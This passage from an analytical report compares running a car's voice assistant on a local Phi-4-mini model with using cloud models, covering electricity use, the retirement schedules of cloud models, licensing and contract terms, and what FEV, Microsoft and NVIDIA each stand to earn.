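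The cost argument is even weaker if the system is only a backup, as FEV describes it. If the local model handled only the 2% of commands given without a connection, it would save 68 cents per car compared with Luna and $16 compared with Astra, both less than the engineering costs. A backup may still be worth buying because drivers want the dashboard to respond in a tunnel. To save a substantial amount on cloud services, the local model has to handle most commands even when the connection is good.

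### Electricity

Answering commands uses almost no electricity. If the computer draws an extra 100 watts for one second per command, ten commands a day add up to:

100 W × 3,650 s = 365,000 joules, or about 0.1 kWh a year

At an assumed $0.30 per kWh, that costs the driver 3 cents a year.

Keeping the computer ready for commands uses far more energy than answering them. If a separate computer draws 30 watts while it waits and the car is used for an hour a day, it would use 11 kWh a year, about 100 times as much as the answers themselves. That would cost $3.30. If the model runs on a computer that is already running the driving software, most of this extra consumption disappears.

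It would be a mistake to leave the computer on in a parked car so that it can answer as soon as the driver gets in. At 20 watts for 23 hours a day, it would use 168 kWh a year, which would cost the driver about $50. That is enough energy to drive an electric car about 900 km. In a petrol car, the computer would drain a typical 12-volt battery in about a day and a half. Starting the computer when the driver unlocks the door avoids nearly all of this energy use.

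### Cloud models retire long before cars do

Microsoft released Phi-3 mini in April 2024 and retired it from its cloud catalogue 16 months later, on 30 August 2025. It recommended Phi-4-mini-instruct as the replacement for both Phi-3 mini and Phi-3.5-vision. Phi-4-mini can't process images, so a carmaker that used Phi-3.5-vision for a camera function would have needed a different model.

Microsoft's servers return an error for every request to a retired model. A car that depended on that model would lose its voice control unless the carmaker had already switched to another. The replacement may also be retired soon. When Microsoft retired the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in August 2025, it suggested a newer version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, and then scheduled that version's retirement for July 2026.

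Microsoft's guidance for its government cloud sets a retirement date for generally available models 18 months after their commercial launch. At that pace, a car would need ten models in 15 years. The carmaker would have to repeat its accuracy tests at each of the nine changes, because a new model can misinterpret commands that the old one handled correctly. If each change cost $1 million, the cloud version would cost $9 more per car across a fleet of a million, offsetting nearly half of the local version's extra engineering costs. Fine-tuned models can get more time. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 running until October 2027, a year longer than the original.

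Phi-4-mini-instruct was still generally available in June 2026, and Microsoft's schedule gave no retirement date. By December it had been out for 22 months, longer than Phi-3 mini lasted in the catalogue. Aion Instruct was already replacing it in Edge, so the catalogue is very unlikely to still offer Phi-4-mini in 2041.

That wouldn't stop a copy running in a car, because the MIT licence sets no end date. The main condition is that copies include Microsoft's copyright notice and the licence text. Microsoft gives no warranty and has no duty to fix faults, so the carmaker should keep its own copies of the parameters, the training data and the software that builds the model for each chip. Otherwise it may be unable to produce a corrected version ten years from now.

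The licence covers Microsoft's original model but doesn't require FEV to share its changes. A carmaker that hires FEV needs a contract that gives it the fine-tuned parameters and the right to have another company modify them. Without that contract, the carmaker might depend on FEV instead of on a cloud provider's schedule for retiring models.

The local model will also become outdated. The car's memory and computing power are fixed when it leaves the factory, so it may not be able to run a much better model released in 2035. A cloud assistant can switch to such a model at once, but it needs a network that still supports the car's modem. When American mobile operators shut down their 3G networks in 2022, many older cars lost their connected services.

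### What each company could earn

FEV would earn mainly from engineering work. It could receive much of the assumed $5 million for extra development, plus part of the spending on work that a cloud version would also need. It might also charge a licence fee for its fine-tuned model, though it hasn't announced one. FEV can be paid for a project even if the carmaker never recovers the cost through lower cloud bills, so carmakers should ask for the calculation behind FEV's cost claim.

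Microsoft earns nothing directly when a carmaker installs a downloaded copy of Phi-4-mini. Its income comes from the cloud, where it charges separately for training, hourly hosting and tokens for fine-tuned versions of the model. If a local copy handled the commands instead, Microsoft would lose about $7 per car in token sales over 15 years. But the same commands could bring in hundreds of dollars if they went to the leading models that Microsoft also sells access to. Microsoft therefore has more to gain if the local model remains a backup and the carmaker keeps using Azure for everything else. FEV's plan to replace cloud functions would reduce Microsoft's sales.

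NVIDIA has the most to gain from local processing, because every car needs a computer. If carmakers added a separate one to a million cars at the assumed $1,000 each, they would spend $1 billion, shared among NVIDIA, the memory makers and the companies that assemble the computers. In cars that already have DRIVE AGX, the assistant brings NVIDIA no extra hardware sale at first, but it gives carmakers another reason to choose NVIDIA's computer over a competitor's, and perhaps to order a more powerful version. NVIDIA also sells many of the chips that run cloud models, so it can still make money if a carmaker chooses the cloud.
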